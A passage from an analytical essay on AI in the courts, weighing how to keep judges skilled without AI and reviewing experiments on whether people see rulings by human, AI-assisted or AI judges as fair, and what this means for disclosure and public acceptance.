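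For the example court, regular practice without AI would require a moderate expansion, with 10% more judges and the clerks and courtrooms they need. With 22 judges, it could decide 5% of its cases without AI, hold four drill days a year and still decide about 2,100 cases a month, as many as 20 judges who never practise. After an outage, it could suspend the practice, since the judges would just have worked without AI for a month, and clear the backlog in under four months instead of a year. The court would have to find out from its own drills whether 5% is enough to keep the judges skilled.

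## Whether people regard a human ruling as fairer

Paying to keep judges skilled may be worthwhile even if software decides cases just as accurately, because people may be more willing to accept a ruling from a person. If the woman in the age discrimination case loses, whether she appeals, settles or gives up may depend on how she thinks the court treated her as well as on the result.

Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, summarises decades of psychological research on perceived fairness. People are happier when they win, but their acceptance of a decision and respect for the court depend more on whether the procedure seemed fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that they look for four things: a chance to put their side, an authority that is trying to be fair, treatment as a full member of society, and neutrality. AI might do well on neutrality but badly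 on the other three.

People also value being heard even when it is unlikely to change the result. Some legal philosophers go further and hold that a hearing is valuable whatever its outcome, because it treats a person as someone with a view of her own. Peluso Lopes thinks the psychological findings support this view. But the findings show only that people care about being heard, which doesn't settle whether a hearing that changes nothing has value.

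### Robot judges in three cases

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments on whether Americans see human judges as fairer than AI ones. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, matched to the US population by age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one story about a man called John Smith, in which an arbitrator refused him a refund on a $2,500 camera, a court denied him bail on a drug charge, or he received the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter.

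The researchers also randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had reached the result. In an AI hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. The stories presented both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. Replacing the human with an algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.47 points. A hearing raised it by 0.30, and an understandable decision by 0.31. The gap between the human and AI ratings was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. Chen and colleagues stress that these differences between cases could be chance, so they found no evidence that people insist more on a human when the stakes are higher. However, the gap did widen with the stakes, and the experiment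 was too small to rule out a real increase.

The type of case affected the ratings more than the type of judge did. On average, participants rated the AI that sentenced John 4.4 and the human arbitrator who refused his refund only 3.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, although the cases differed in many other ways.

The second experiment, run in March 2021 with 5,086 recruits, used only the bail story. The fairness gap in favor of human judges was 0.58 points. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision by 0.30, with no clear difference in these effects between human and AI judges. Together the two effects were about as large as the gap, so participants rated an AI judge that offered both about the same as a human judge who offered neither. The paper at one point describes this as a finding about sentencing, which the second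 experiment didn't cover.

Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It works only if the human judge offers less than the AI judge. When both held a hearing, people still rated the human judge about 0.65 points fairer. The result is therefore most relevant to courts that now decide cases on paper and give reasons few people can follow. Even for those courts, the comparison included only about 630 people on each side, so it could have missed a remaining gap of about 0.2 points.

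### What lies behind the gap

The researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to speak. They then estimated how much of the gap each belief explained.

| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
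| Understanding of John's perspective | 12.0% |
| John's chance to voice his arguments | 2.0% |

If these estimates are right, people prefer human judges largely because they expect them to do the job better. The preference should then weaken if AI proves more accurate and people come to believe it. But the estimates assume that no hidden trait influenced both a participant's beliefs and her fairness rating, and nobody can check that. Chen and colleagues adjusted for general trust in legal authorities, but someone who dislikes computers might rate an AI judge as both inaccurate and unfair. The four beliefs also leave almost 30% of the gap unexplained, and some of that could come from wanting a human judge for its own sake.

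### When the judge uses AI

Courts are considering AI to assist judges far more often than AI to replace them. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) tested views of AI assistance among 1,800 people recruited online in the United States, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and white participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone.

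| Measure | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Words chosen to describe the decision (higher is more positive) | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

The penalty for AI assistance was real but small on the first two measures. If one participant read about the unaided judge and another read about the judge with an AI tool, the first would give the higher procedural justice score about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. However, most of the questions behind these two scores asked about judges in general, such as whether they are "fair and impartial", and one short story was unlikely to change people's answers much. The words participants chose were about the judge in the story, and the penalty was larger on that measure. On every measure, the judge who used both expertise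 and AI scored closer to the unaided judge than to the one who relied entirely on AI, though only slightly closer on legitimacy.

The scores don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than white and Hispanic participants did. Black participants gave the AI-assisted judge 3.36 for bail and 3.32 for sentencing, while white participants gave 3.38 and 3.37. Black participants rated the judge who relied entirely on AI higher than the other groups did in sentencing, but lower in bail. Each group had only about 100 people, so these results are weak support for any claim that AI would win over communities that distrust the courts.

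In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), law professor Joseph Avery describes giving participants an identically worded ruling on the use of a public park. He told some that the court had relied on its own deliberation, some that it had used AI for research, and some that AI had researched and drafted the opinion and the court had merely approved it. Participants who believed AI had drafted the opinion thought it had less moral authority, was less able to shape people's moral beliefs, and was less connected to social norms. AI research alone caused a smaller drop.

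This is the most direct evidence that people might value an AI-free ruling, because even the judge who used AI only for research lost some standing with participants. Avery (2025), in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, concludes that law influenced by AI "is not law as we know it". Participants' ratings don't support so strong a conclusion, because people may respect a ruling less and still regard it as binding.

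A nationally representative experiment in Kenya by Brian Flanagan and colleagues, reported in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey*, found no such penalty. People saw an AI clerk's influence on a case as no less legitimate than a human clerk's. Kenyans may think differently from Americans, but the studies also made different comparisons. Avery, like Fine and colleagues, compared a judge who used AI with one who worked alone, while Flanagan and colleagues compared an AI clerk with a human one. Both results could be true if people would rather judges worked without help. The Kenyan comparison is more relevant to courts where clerks already do much of the research.

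Other research is mixed too. *Algorithms in the court* cites studies in which people saw algorithms as less fair than humans, and others in which perceived fairness depended on the task. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters, though a useful decision can still seem unfair to the person who loses.

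### Telling people about the AI

Every participant in Avery's experiment read the same ruling, so the lower ratings came entirely from what they learned about how the court had produced it. This gives courts a reason not to disclose their use of AI, and the Los Angeles court's narrow disclosure rule usually allows it not to.

Avery concedes that courts that have adopted AI have not measurably lost public trust, but argues that adoption is still early and much of it is hidden from the public. If so, trust has held up partly because people don't know about the AI, and it could fall when they find out. A litigant who learned about it from a stray chatbot message in her judgment, as could have happened in Chubut, would probably be angrier than one the court had told at the start.

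The wording of a disclosure may also affect trust. If a notice reads only "This ruling was prepared with AI", the woman in the example could assume the worst. She might react better to a notice that the judge had read the depositions and decided the motion before using a tool to check citations. The experiments by Avery and by Fine and colleagues didn't test notices like these, but a court could easily test them. Under CEPEJ's rule that parties may know which elements of a ruling AI helped to produce, the more specific notice would be preferable, as long as it was true.

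Judges' confidence in AI may not reassure the public. Fine and colleagues found that participants who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more, especially if they were Black, and concluded that judges' endorsement shapes public trust. But both answers came from the same questionnaire, and people who like AI may assume that judges agree with them.

### From a preference to a legal requirement

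Even a strong preference for human judges wouldn't by itself show that the law should require them. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, taking away the hearing lowered the fairness rating about half as much as replacing the judge with an algorithm did. Yet courts decide many motions without a hearing, because holding one every time would cost too much. The preference for hearings is a reason to offer more of them, and lawmakers weigh it against the expense. Chen and colleagues likewise treat the preference for human judges as a reason to use them, but not necessarily a decisive one.

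Some preferences shouldn't count. If a survey found that people thought male judges were fairer, nobody would conclude that the law should require male judges. Supporters of human judges can answer that such a rule would wrong the women it excluded, whereas software has no right to a judicial career. That is a good answer, but it shows that popularity alone doesn't justify a preference. If people prefer human judges because they think them more accurate, the strength of that reason depends on how well founded the belief is.

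Preferences may also change with familiarity. Chen and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when few participants could have had a long conversation with a machine. People who now use chatbots daily may be more comfortable with an AI judge, or less comfortable if they have found invented facts in a chatbot's answers. A law based on the 2021 ratings could soon be out of date, so legislators who relied on such evidence should plan to review the law.

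Survey participants aren't litigants either. They spent a few minutes on a stranger's case and had nothing at stake. In Chen and colleagues' study, John always lost, so they couldn't test whether the winning side cares who decided. Neither they nor Avery nor Fine and colleagues varied how long the litigant had to wait. The woman in the example might prefer an unaided judge if she could have one tomorrow, but prefer an AI-assisted ruling in two months to an unaided one in fourteen. Researchers could put that choice to people with pending cases and vary the length of the wait at random. Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could make courts seem fairer overall by letting more people have their disputes decided in public.

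People can be wrong about whether a procedure is fair. Chen and colleagues warn that a cynical designer could offer long hearings that never affect the outcome, or soothing explanations that have nothing to do with how the system decided. Both might raise fairness ratings. A careful process could also seem unfair to someone who lost and found the reasons hard to follow. A legislature that relied on ratings alone might therefore approve a sham procedure and reject a careful one.

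### Whether courts depend on acceptance

A strong argument for human judges is that courts can't function unless most people accept their rulings. Suppose a court orders 10,000 people a year to pay a debt, and 8,000 pay without further action. If 5% of those 8,000 refused because AI had made the decision, the court would have 400 more cases to enforce. At two hours each, those cases would take 800 hours, or half a judge's working year, out of the time AI saved.

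These numbers are invented. The experiments don't supply real ones, because Chen and colleagues and Fine and colleagues measured opinions about a story, not whether anyone paid, obeyed or appealed. The link between perceived fairness and obedience comes from research on human authorities. It is reasonable to expect some loss of compliance under AI judges, but a rating 0.58 points lower isn't enough to estimate how much.

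Richard Re's *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) predicts that some courts may disallow AI writing tools to keep claiming the authority that comes from authorship. A court could do this on its own, without a law binding every court. It would gain authority only if the public believed its judges obeyed the ban, and a single exposed breach could leave it worse off than a court that had openly allowed AI. Re also expects judges to use AI to make their opinions more persuasive, and the public to become more cynical in response. Fluent opinions might then win less acceptance than they do now.

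Under the argument from acceptance, courts also can't conceal their use of AI. If a litigant accepts a ruling only because she doesn't know that AI drafted it, the court can't cite her acceptance as a source of its authority. The court has to tell her how it works and see whether she still accepts the result.

On the present evidence, public acceptance is a better argument for having a human make the final decision than for keeping AI out of the ruling entirely. Fine and colleagues found that relying entirely on AI reduced a judge's perceived fairness and legitimacy about twice as much as using it alongside expertise, and the Kenyan participants didn't mind an AI clerk. Some people will still care strongly about having an unaided judge. A court could let them ask for one, much as parties to an arbitration can choose their process. But in the age discrimination case, the employee might want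 an unaided judge while the employer wants a quick ruling, and the court would need a rule for choosing between their preferences.
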